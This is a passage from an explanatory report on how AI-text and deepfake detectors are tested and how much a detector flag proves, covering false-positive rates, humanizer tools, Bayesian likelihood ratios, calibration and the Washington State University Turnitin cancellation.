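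The AI texts used to test a detector should come from models that people use now, and researchers should produce them in the way the accused person allegedly did. If someone is accused of having a model write a whole essay, researchers should have models write whole essays. If the rule also forbids AI polishing, they also need human drafts that a model has polished.

The human and AI sets should match the disputed text in genre, length and type of writer, and they should match each other in everything except who wrote them. Otherwise the detector may be responding to some other difference. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained their own classifiers for *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* on a collection whose human texts were largely fiction. The classifiers scored 95 to 97 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are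 correct. On a second collection, with human texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, they scored 67 to 77.

Formatting can cause the same problem. AI models often produce curved quotation marks and long dashes, which databases of older papers convert to plain characters, so a classifier could learn to spot punctuation. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) converted all their texts to plain characters before training detectors on them.

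Evaluators have to fix a detector's threshold before they see the results. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), Originality.ai with a threshold of 0.5 missed 37% of the passages that Claude Opus 4 wrote. When Jabarian and Imas instead picked, for each genre, the threshold that worked best on the test passages themselves, the detector missed at most about 4% in any genre. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, and no user could have known these values in advance. It is sounder to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, find the threshold that achieves it on one set of human texts, and then measure the errors on a different set.

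Detector evaluations should report results by subgroup. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages (4%). Of those 19, 16 were fiction, so the false positive rate was 10% for fiction and about 1% for everything else. The 10% rate is the relevant one when the flagged text is a short story.

Finally, someone has to repeat the study whenever the detector or the models change. Nakajima and Mizuno measured what happens otherwise. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the journal PNAS, published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to key points and then expanded them into a new abstract. The researchers trained detectors on these abstracts and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

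Detectors trained on a model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught over 85% in 18 of 20 cases, but in the other two they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These were the versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors', so a change in vocabulary might be an easy way to tell that a detector needs retesting. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI versions also caught almost none of the rewrites by the older GPT-4.

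Running a separate detector for each model and accepting a flag from any of them raises the false-positive rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors this way, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their errors had been fully independent, the figure would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A teacher who tries several detectors until one gives a flag is also combining them, so the student's risk of being wrongly flagged is higher than the false-positive rate of any one detector.

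### Abstracts before and after AI editing

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) compares how detectors score AI-polished and AI-ghostwritten abstracts. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash produced a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored the originals and the Gemini versions, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag. The researchers then ran all the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors, and scored them again.

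Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the light rewrites (those based on the abstract alone) from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Pangram missed about 3% of the entirely new abstracts and GPTZero about 15%. After the humanizer reworded the AI-written texts, the detectors flagged only 1.5% to 4% of them.

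Karr and colleagues conclude that honest users of AI editing run a higher risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer. This seems right as a description of the incentives, but their prompt told the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like". That is a heavier edit than correcting grammar, so the 38–80% does not measure how often a student who only fixed commas would be flagged. A flag on a light rewrite is also correct under a ban on all AI use, and is a false accusation only if the rule permits polishing. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, so some cheats may avoid a flag but submit a worse essay.

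Pangram flagged none of the 306 abstracts in this study, but its true false-positive rate on such abstracts could still be about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.99^306, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. The 3/n limit from the last section, known as the rule of three, comes from the same calculation. A true rate p produces no errors in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Here the limit is 3/306, or about 1%. At that rate, a university that screened 20,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

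Karr and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for this rate. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing data. When the original sample contains no errors, the new samples can't contain any either, so the method makes the rate look more certain than it is.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Abstracts are not much like student writing. The large test that comes closest is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which used 7,462 applications to a public policy master's program in the United States from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated any flag from 2020–22 as a false positive. A few of those applicants might have used earlier AI tools, in which case the true false-positive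 rates are slightly lower. The essays were private, so a detector is less likely to have trained on them.

Both detectors can label a text as AI, human or mixed. Counting only "AI" labels, Isley and colleagues found that Pangram flagged at most 0.1% of essays in each of the three years, and GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% with high confidence. But an applicant submits several essays, any of which could be falsely flagged. The share of applicants with at least one false flag averaged 0.3% for Pangram and 0.8% for GPTZero, which reached 1.4% in 2022.

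If "mixed" counts as a flag, Pangram flagged at least one essay from 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. A university that bans any use of AI might well treat "mixed" as evidence of a violation, and the test would then have wrongly implicated nearly one applicant in eight in 2022. The "inconclusive" answers of firearms examiners raise the same counting problem.

Isley and colleagues chose their definitions of a flag by comparing several on these same essays and keeping the ones that stayed below 1%. The 0.3% and 0.8% are therefore biased low, though probably only slightly, since there were only a handful of definitions to choose from. They also found that stray text affected the detectors' results. Removing headers and essay questions from the files changed 1,015 labels, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An instructor who pastes in a whole file, including the assignment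 question, may get a higher error rate than the study reports.

### Other tests of the leading detectors

The other independent tests broadly agree that Pangram and GPTZero seldom flag unaided human prose. Jabarian and Imas tested 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news articles, reviews, résumés and novels, and found no false positives for Pangram at a threshold of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.7% for GPTZero. About half of the passages were excerpts from old novels on Project Gutenberg, which may be easier than student essays to tell from modern AI prose. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, reports that neither detector flagged any of 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors.

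| Tested by | Human texts | Pangram flags | GPTZero flags | Highest true rate for Pangram that fits (roughly) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 from a public benchmark | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 | 0.7% | 0.15% |
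| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–18 | 1 | not tested | 0.11% |

The last column assumes that the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so if a detector tends to be right or wrong about an author's style as a whole, the effective sample size is closer to 99 than to 495, and the limit would be about 3%.

Other products do far worse. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test of five tools on ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article 0% AI. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai's were all 71% or higher. Ten articles are enough to show that Sidekicker.ai is useless for this purpose, but too few to show that a detector is good, since a tool with a false-positive rate of 10% would flag none of the ten about a third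 of the time. Jabarian and Imas tested an open-source classifier built on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2, and it flagged about 90% or more of human passages at every threshold they tried.

How often a detector misses AI text depends heavily on how the text was produced. Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write in the style of a particular author after reading five passages by that author. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini wrote.

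When Jabarian and Imas passed AI text through the humanizer StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages, whereas GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr and colleagues found that another humanizer, Undetectable AI, defeated both detectors. These findings are compatible because the humanizers, texts and detector versions were all different, but they show that nobody should call a detector "robust to humanizers" without naming the humanizer.

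### Human readers and chatbots

Many accusations start with a reader who thinks a text sounds machine-written. Isley and colleagues tested such judgments by asking five admissions staff to rate up to 100 essays each on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". GPTZero had labeled half of the essays as AI. When one essay from each half was compared, the staff had rated the one labeled as AI as more machine-like about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they thought AI had probably written an essay, GPTZero had also labeled it as AI in 68% of cases.

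These figures measure how well the staff agreed with GPTZero, whose labels are not ground truth, so the staff's real accuracy could be somewhat better or worse. The staff also varied a great deal, and one of them gave almost every essay the same rating. Practice may help. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately.

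Suspicion can harm a writer even if nobody makes an accusation. The admissions office did not screen essays with a detector, but staff in the experiment gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's label. When a reader's suspicion is wrong, the writer has no detector score to contest.

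A chatbot is worse than a colleague at judging whether a text is AI-written. Karr and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, judge the same abstracts as the commercial detectors. It flagged 46.7% of the originals from 2013–15 as AI-written. A larger model might do better, but someone would have to measure its error rate before relying on it.

### Writers working in a second language

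The best-known finding about detectors, that they are unfair to non-native writers of English, comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell summarizes. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English, and the average false-positive rate was 61.3%. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays. All seven flagged 18, which had unusually low perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made the detectors less likely to flag the essays as AI-written.

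This result is out of date for the leading detectors, which have changed a great deal since 2023. Later evidence points mostly the other way. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no sign of bias against non-native writers. However, they designed the detectors for that one exam, so their result shows that the bias is avoidable but doesn't show whether commercial products avoid it.

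The admissions study is more relevant because it used commercial detectors on real applicants. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, and the comparison with 2020–22 makes bias a less likely explanation for that gap. But GPTZero had flagged at most a few dozen applicants from those earlier years, so the comparison could miss a modest bias. People who apply to a competitive master's program also probably write better English than many first-year students, so the finding may not apply to those students.

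Nakajima and Mizuno, however, still cite research showing higher false-positive rates for non-native writers, and the University of Kentucky warns that predictable phrasing puts some writers at greater risk. Karr and colleagues point to another way detectors could be unfair to non-native writers. People who draft in a second language have more reason to ask a model to smooth their English, and even where the rules allow that, they face the 38–80% flag rate on light rewrites. A detector could therefore flag this group more often than others even if it treated everyone's unaided prose alike. None of these studies directly measured whether this happens, and it is probably the question about bias that most needs an answer now.

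### What vendors say, and why the numbers don't line up

Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* gives the product's false-positive rate as 1 in 10,000. According to Karr and colleagues, Pangram also claims 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero claims a 0.08% false-positive rate. Pudasaini and colleagues report that Turnitin claims to be wrong on less than 1% of whole documents and less than 4% of sentences.

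Pangram's claim holds up reasonably well on unaided human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno found one error in 5,000 abstracts, which is compatible with any true rate between 0.0005% and 0.11%. That range includes the claimed 1 in 10,000, but also a rate ten times higher. GPTZero's error rate of 0.1% to 0.3% on admissions essays is a little above the company's own figure, though the company measured a later version.

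Karr and colleagues disagree. They argue that vendors' claimed error rates of less than 1% are inconsistent with the results on unmodified abstracts from 2023–25, of which Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. But they concede that nobody knows how many of those abstracts' authors used AI. Nakajima and Mizuno cite research estimating that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 show signs of AI editing. The same detectors flagged none of the abstracts from ten years earlier in the same four fields, so the simplest explanation is that many of the newer flags were correct.

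Vendors' accuracy figures are more misleading about misses. Here is how often Pangram alone failed to flag AI text in three of the studies:

| Tested by | Version | Kind of AI text | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Written from a short prompt | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | New abstract written from an article | 3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | Abstract rewritten by GPT-5 | 6.5% |
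| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Imitation of a particular author | 10% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | Light rewrite of a human abstract | 20–36% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | Abstract rewritten by Muse-Glimmer | 80% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | AI abstracts after Undetectable AI | 97–98% |

Averaging these figures or picking the one that suits an argument would be misleading, because the studies used different texts and defined a miss differently. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only if Pangram called the text fully human. Epoch AI also counted "mixed" as a miss; otherwise its 10% would be 6%. Karr and colleagues ignored the labels and used a score cutoff of 0.5. For light rewrites, whether a flag counts as a success or a false alarm depends on whether the researcher labels the text "AI" or "human with help".

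The same detector has different false-positive rates per sentence, per essay and per applicant. Jabarian and Imas found higher rates on passages under 50 words, where Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews. Each rate also applies to a particular version of the detector. Isley and colleagues used Pangram 3.1, Karr and colleagues used 3.2, and Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno used 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on September 30, 2026. The company's current detector may be better, but these studies did not test it.

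The gap is even wider for Orion Newby's history essay at Adelphi, because none of these groups tested Turnitin or used coursework by first-year students who had help from a tutor.

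## Working out how much a detector result proves

Turnitin gave Orion Newby's essay a score of 100%. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the share of a submission's qualifying text that likely came from a language model. The score therefore meant that the software had classed every passage it could score as AI-like, but it did not show how certain any of those classifications were.

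Other companies' percentages measure different things. GPTZero's is the software's confidence in its label for the whole text, so "100% AI" is not the share of sentences labeled as AI. Pangram has explained its percentage in two ways. Spero (2025), the company's chief executive, wrote in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a 99% score meant 99% confidence that AI had produced some part of the passage. In Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a score of 50% means that half the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing.

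Pangram 4, released in July 2026, gives programmers a different kind of score. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells an AI writing tool, gives the formula as the model's probability that the text is AI-generated plus half its probability that the text is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a 100% probability that the text is AI-assisted, or from a 50% probability that it is purely AI-generated and a 50% probability that it is purely human.

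None of these numbers is the chance that AI wrote the essay. GPTZero's comes closest, because the company reports an error rate of under 2% for results it labels "highly confident". But that figure depends on the base rate of AI-written text in the collection the company tested, which may be very different from the base rate in a particular class.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining error rates with the base rate, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 are the same as a probability of 1%, and odds of 19 to 1 are the same as 95%. For two competing accounts, A and B, of how someone produced a text:

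odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if A is true) ÷ P(evidence if B is true)

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each account A, given the evidence E, as P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A) ÷ P(E). Dividing the equation for one account by the equation for the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, so the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

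Schnell's imaginary detector flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 95 ÷ 5 = 19. Multiplying the starting odds by 19 gives the same answers as counting essays did. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%, and at 50% they rise from 1:1 to 19:1, or 95%. At a base rate of 10%, they rise from 1:9 to 19:9, or 68%.

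The 19 is the same in all three cases, and it is the only part that an examiner can measure. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, describe a division of labor in which the examiner reports the likelihood ratio and the court supplies the rest, namely the prior odds and the costs of the two possible mistakes. A finding against the person makes sense if

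likelihood ratio > (cost of a false finding ÷ cost of a missed one) × prior odds of innocence.

Suppose a panel thinks that punishing an innocent student is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, and that one essay in ten is AI-written. It needs a likelihood ratio above 10 × 9 = 90, so a flag from Schnell's detector is not enough. The balance of probabilities treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so under that standard the ratio only has to be above 9, and the flag is enough.

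A panel can work backwards from the odds it requires, without guessing how many students in a class cheat. That rate may be unknown, and it may seem unfair to judge a student partly by what classmates do. To reach odds of 10 to 1 with a likelihood ratio of 19, the panel would need to have believed before the flag that there was at least a 34% chance that a model wrote the essay. It can then ask whether anything apart from the detector justifies that belief.

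### The same flag against two alternatives

The abstracts study by Karr and colleagues gives real figures for this comparison. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the 2013–15 abstracts that a model wrote from the article, and the table below compares that rate with the rates for the other two kinds of abstract. Pangram flagged none of the unaided abstracts. Dividing by a rate of zero would make a flag infinitely strong evidence, so the table uses the upper limit of that rate, about 1%.

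| Alternative to "a model wrote it" | Flag rate under the alternative | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Result if the two accounts began with even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person wrote it unaided | At most about 1% | At least about 100 | 99% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 64.4% | 1.5 | 60% |

All three accounts are often possible. If 80 of 100 writers work unaided, 10 have a model polish their drafts and 10 have a model do the writing, Pangram would flag about 0.8, 6.4 and 9.7 of them, respectively, or 17 in all. If the rule bans all AI use, about 95% of the flagged writers broke it. If the rule allows polishing, only 57% did.

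The 100 and the 1.5 come from published abstracts, not student essays, so they are only illustrations and nobody should quote them in a disciplinary case. The figures for essays might be better or worse. Isley and colleagues found that Pangram wrongly labeled at most 0.1% of admissions essays as AI, which would make a flag about ten times stronger as evidence against unaided writing. But they relied on earlier research for how often detectors miss AI text, so their study measured only one of the two rates in the ratio.

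The weight also depends on what counts as a flag. According to Pangram's *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3, scores between 0.5 and 0.75 indicate "moderately AI-assisted" text. In that version, the 0.5 cutoff that Karr and colleagues used would flag such text as well as ghostwriting. Pangram reports that version 4 gives the "fully AI" label to 0.01% of student writing polished with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini. If that is right, the label is very strong evidence against light polishing with those tools. Kharisma found no outside test of version 4 as of August 2026, and it is unclear whether the figure would hold for the heavier rewriting that Karr and colleagues requested.

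### One student, forty papers

False positives add up when a university screens everything. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest student who submits 40 papers has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of at least one false flag. At Pangram's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, the risk over 40 papers is only 0.4%. An academic whom Kharisma quotes estimates that a student hands in 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing over four years. Screening all of them would falsely flag about 5% to 10% of honest students at least once, even at the lower rate.

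This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. At the other extreme, a detector might flag everything by the 1% of students whose style it misclassifies and nothing by anyone else. Far fewer honest students would then get flags, but each of them would get 40, and a panel would probably take the repetition as proof.

Screening also changes what one flag proves about a student. Say a panel thinks there is an even chance that a student had a model write exactly one of the 40 papers, and the detector flags one paper with a likelihood ratio of 95. The even odds apply to the whole degree, so the odds that the student cheated on the flagged paper, rather than on none, began at 1 to 40. The flag raises them to 95 to 40, a probability of about 70%. A panel that multiplied its even odds by 95 would instead be 99% sure of cheating.

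Washington State University used an estimate of false flags to justify cancelling its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the provost's office, Davis (2026) told instructors that Turnitin had analyzed 148,547 assessments in fall 2024 and that "even if" the false-positive rate was 1%, the software had likely flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly. That figure is 148,547 multiplied by an assumed 1%. The university did not count the actual false flags, which would have required knowing who wrote each paper.

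The true number could be lower or higher. In 2023, Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of less than 1% for documents that it scored as more than 20% AI, based on a check of 800,000 older papers, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Davis cites a range of 1–2% and refers to studies that found higher rates. The calculation also assumes that students wrote all the assessments themselves. If they had used AI for a fifth of them, the 1% would apply only to the other four-fifths and give about 1,190 false positives.

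The memo does not give the total number of flags, so even a correct count of false flags would not show how far to trust a flag. With 1,485 false flags, about 90% of flags would be right if Turnitin flagged 15,000 papers, but only about half if it flagged 3,000.

Davis also reports that a third of the university's hearing-board cases about AI in 2023–25 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser offered only a detector result. Those findings reflect a lack of evidence, and some of the students may have used AI. In WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a faculty member replied that the university already banned relying on the detector alone, and that some instructors used a flag only as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. That is a fair defense of careful instructors,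 but the hearing-board figure suggests that many instructors ignored the ban.

### Calibration

An examiner who reduces a score to "flag" or "no flag" loses information, because 0.99 is presumably stronger evidence than 0.51. To use the score itself, the examiner has to calibrate it, which means converting it into a likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of those days, the forecasts overstate the chance of rain, even if they rank the days correctly from driest to wettest.

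The simplest way to calibrate a detector is to count. Suppose a university runs it on 1,000 essays that students wrote under supervision and 1,000 that models wrote for the same assignments. If 30 of the AI essays and 2 of the human ones score between 97% and 99%, a score of 98% has a likelihood ratio of about 15. With only two human essays in the band, though, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 60. Examiners usually get a steadier answer by fitting a curve to all the scores. In logistic regression, the standard choice in forensic text and voice comparison, they assume that

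log of the likelihood ratio = α + β × score

and find the α and β that best fit the texts of known origin.

The calibration texts have to resemble the disputed one, but Barlow and colleagues point out that nobody has defined how close is close enough. The examiner has to choose, and the other side's expert can attack the choice. Length matters, for example. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) considers a detector that averages a score over all the words in a text. An average over a quarter as many words varies twice as much by chance, so a threshold that only 1% of long human texts exceed will wrongly flag 12.2% of short ones. When the study used real scores, the average itself also shifted with length, and the false positive rate fell instead of rising, a change in direction that only testing could reveal. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave 1% on texts of 10 tokens (a token is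 a word or part of one). Subject matter can also shift the error rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that thresholds set for 1% false positives on benchmark texts gave higher rates on web pages.

Forensic scientists test calibrated systems with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Applied to a detector, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the AI texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the human texts].

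A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which gives the court no evidence either way, scores 1. A strong ratio for the wrong side gets a much larger penalty than a weak one. For a human-written text, a ratio of 2 in favor of AI gets a penalty of log₂(3) ≈ 1.6, and a ratio of 100 gets log₂(101) ≈ 6.7.

If the owner of Schnell's detector reports an honest ratio of 19 for each flag and 1/19 for each unflagged text, its Cllr is 0.29. If the owner claims 1,000 and 1/1,000, Cllr rises to 0.50, and if the owner claims a million and one in a million, it reaches 1.0, which is no better than having no detector. The detector classifies 95% of texts correctly in all three cases. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes how to split Cllr into the part that comes from confusing the two groups,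 here 0.29, and the part that comes from misstating the strength of the evidence, here everything above 0.29.

Deciding what counts as a good value is harder. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found values from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition alone, with much of the variation probably due to the test data. Testing the system on material like that in the case is more informative. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, did this for a case about recordings of women speaking Australian English. They used recordings of other such women, with the same kinds of audio compression and a range of lengths. They tried the system on recordings of men first, so they could fix any faults without tuning it to the recordings reserved for the final test.

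### Why a second detector adds little

Suppose two detectors each flag 95% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, and both flag the same essay. Each result has a likelihood ratio of 95, so if the detectors' errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 95 × 95, or about 9,000. Negroni and colleagues combine evidence of fake speech this way, by adding the logarithms of the ratios, and state that the sum is valid only under independence.

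Detectors of AI text have made the same errors as one another. If the seven detectors in the 2023 TOEFL study had made independent errors, all seven would have wrongly flagged the same essay at most about 3 times (91 × 0.613^7). They did so 18 times, because they all reacted to predictable prose. These detectors are old, but newer ones could have the same problem.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.54 (kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Some of this agreement comes from both detectors being right. But both also gave higher scores to texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, so both might misjudge a human writer with an unusually academic style. The data don't show whether this happens, because the study pooled human texts with AI rewrites, and neither detector flagged any of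 the older originals.

To find how much a second detector adds, one should look only at essays the first detector flagged and compare how often the second flags the AI-written ones and the human-written ones. Suppose it flags 97% of the AI-written essays and, because it misreads the same styles, 50% of the human-written ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, and the two flags together have a ratio of about 180. An accuser who counts a second detector that agrees must also count any that disagree, such as the two that gave Newby's essay 0%.

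### Adding drafts, edit history and an interview

Evidence about how someone wrote an essay can be more useful than another detector score because it can distinguish between explanations that the detector can't. Suppose the rule allows AI polishing but bans ghostwriting, and Pangram has flagged an essay. The student provides an edit history in which the text grows over several sessions, and explains the argument well in an interview. The flag rates below come from Karr and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

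| Evidence | If a model wrote it | If the student wrote it and a model polished it | If the student wrote it unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram flags the text | 97.4% | 64.4% | 1% |
| The edit history shows gradual writing | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| The student explains the argument well | 40% | 85% | 85% |

The calculation starts with the earlier mix of 10% ghostwritten, 10% polished and 80% unaided essays. It multiplies each starting share by the numbers in its column and rescales the results to add up to 100%. After the flag, the chance of ghostwriting is 57%. The edit history reduces it to 9% and the interview to 4%, and polishing becomes the most likely explanation at 85%. If gradual writing is four times as common among ghostwritten essays as the table assumes, perhaps because students retype what a chatbot gives them, the final chance of ghostwriting is still only 15%.

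The same evidence can also count against the student. Suppose instead that the history shows the whole essay arriving in one paste, and the student can't explain the argument. The paste might happen for 80% of ghostwritten essays, 30% of polished ones and 10% of unaided ones, and the failure to explain for 60% of ghostwritten essays and 15% of the others. The chance of ghostwriting then rises to 94%. A single paste proves little, because some people draft in one program and submit from another. Schnell warns that people can manipulate some writing records, and that time pressure or weak spoken fluency can make an honest student do badly in an interview.

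Another option is to compare the essay with the student's earlier work. Barlow and colleagues study a formal version of this, in which software gives a likelihood ratio for whether the same person wrote two texts. They tested it on collections ranging from text messages to academic papers. However, even if the ratio suggested that the student didn't write the essay, it would not show whether a chatbot, a tutor or a friend did.

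Each row of the table must give the probability of the new evidence when the rows above it are already known. Otherwise a panel counts the same fact twice. For example, an instructor may run only suspiciously polished essays through a detector. The base rate of AI writing is probably higher among those essays than in the whole class. If the panel raises its starting odds for that reason, it cannot count the polish again as separate evidence.

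Washington State has a rule that a detector score should never be the only evidence, and GPTZero and Turnitin both advise against relying on a score alone. A panel can satisfy this rule with the score and an instructor's remark that the vocabulary seems too advanced, even though the detector may have reacted to that same vocabulary.

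## Images, recordings, watermarks and provenance records

An investigator who suspects that a photograph, voice recording or video is synthetic can examine the file for traces that AI generators leave, much as a text detector examines an essay. The investigator can also look for a mark or record that the generator or camera added when it made the file. Anyone can use the first method on any file, but its error rates are uncertain and tend to get worse with each new generator. Some marks have a false-positive rate that one can calculate in advance, but many synthetic files carry no mark.

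### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, usually to show a person doing or saying something they didn't. Researchers often evaluate deepfake detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

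Many deepfake detectors have an AUC close to 1 on the academic datasets their developers used. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or on the deepfake-checking site TrueMedia.org. The average AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic datasets, which left many of them close to chance.

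The best commercial detectors did better, correctly classifying 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The image detector flagged 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Combined with its 82% accuracy, this implies that it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine images. A flag was therefore strong evidence that an image was fake, with a likelihood ratio of several dozen. The absence of a flag was much weaker evidence that an image was genuine, because genuine images went unflagged only about three times as often as fakes.

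The 89% for audio is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped to set the labels they were scored against. Where sources could not settle whether a recording was fake, Chandra and colleagues labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This is a general difficulty with material from the internet, which is realistic but sometimes has to be labeled by judgment.

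For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 genuine clips of people speaking and generated 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video models. They then tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on an older benchmark and 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips. One detector rated a genuine clip as more likely to be fake than a Grok Imagine clip about 86% of the time.

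When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open-source generator, its AUC on Grok videos rose from 0.67 to 0.97, but its AUC on Kling 3.0 videos stayed at about 0.70. Retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average AUC. A detector's performance on one generator therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another, and investigators often don't know which generator to suspect.

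People are a poor substitute. In the same study, student volunteers caught 53% of the fakes and called 24% of the genuine clips fake. An ordinary viewer's opinion that a clip looks fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, although these clips were silent and lasted only five seconds.

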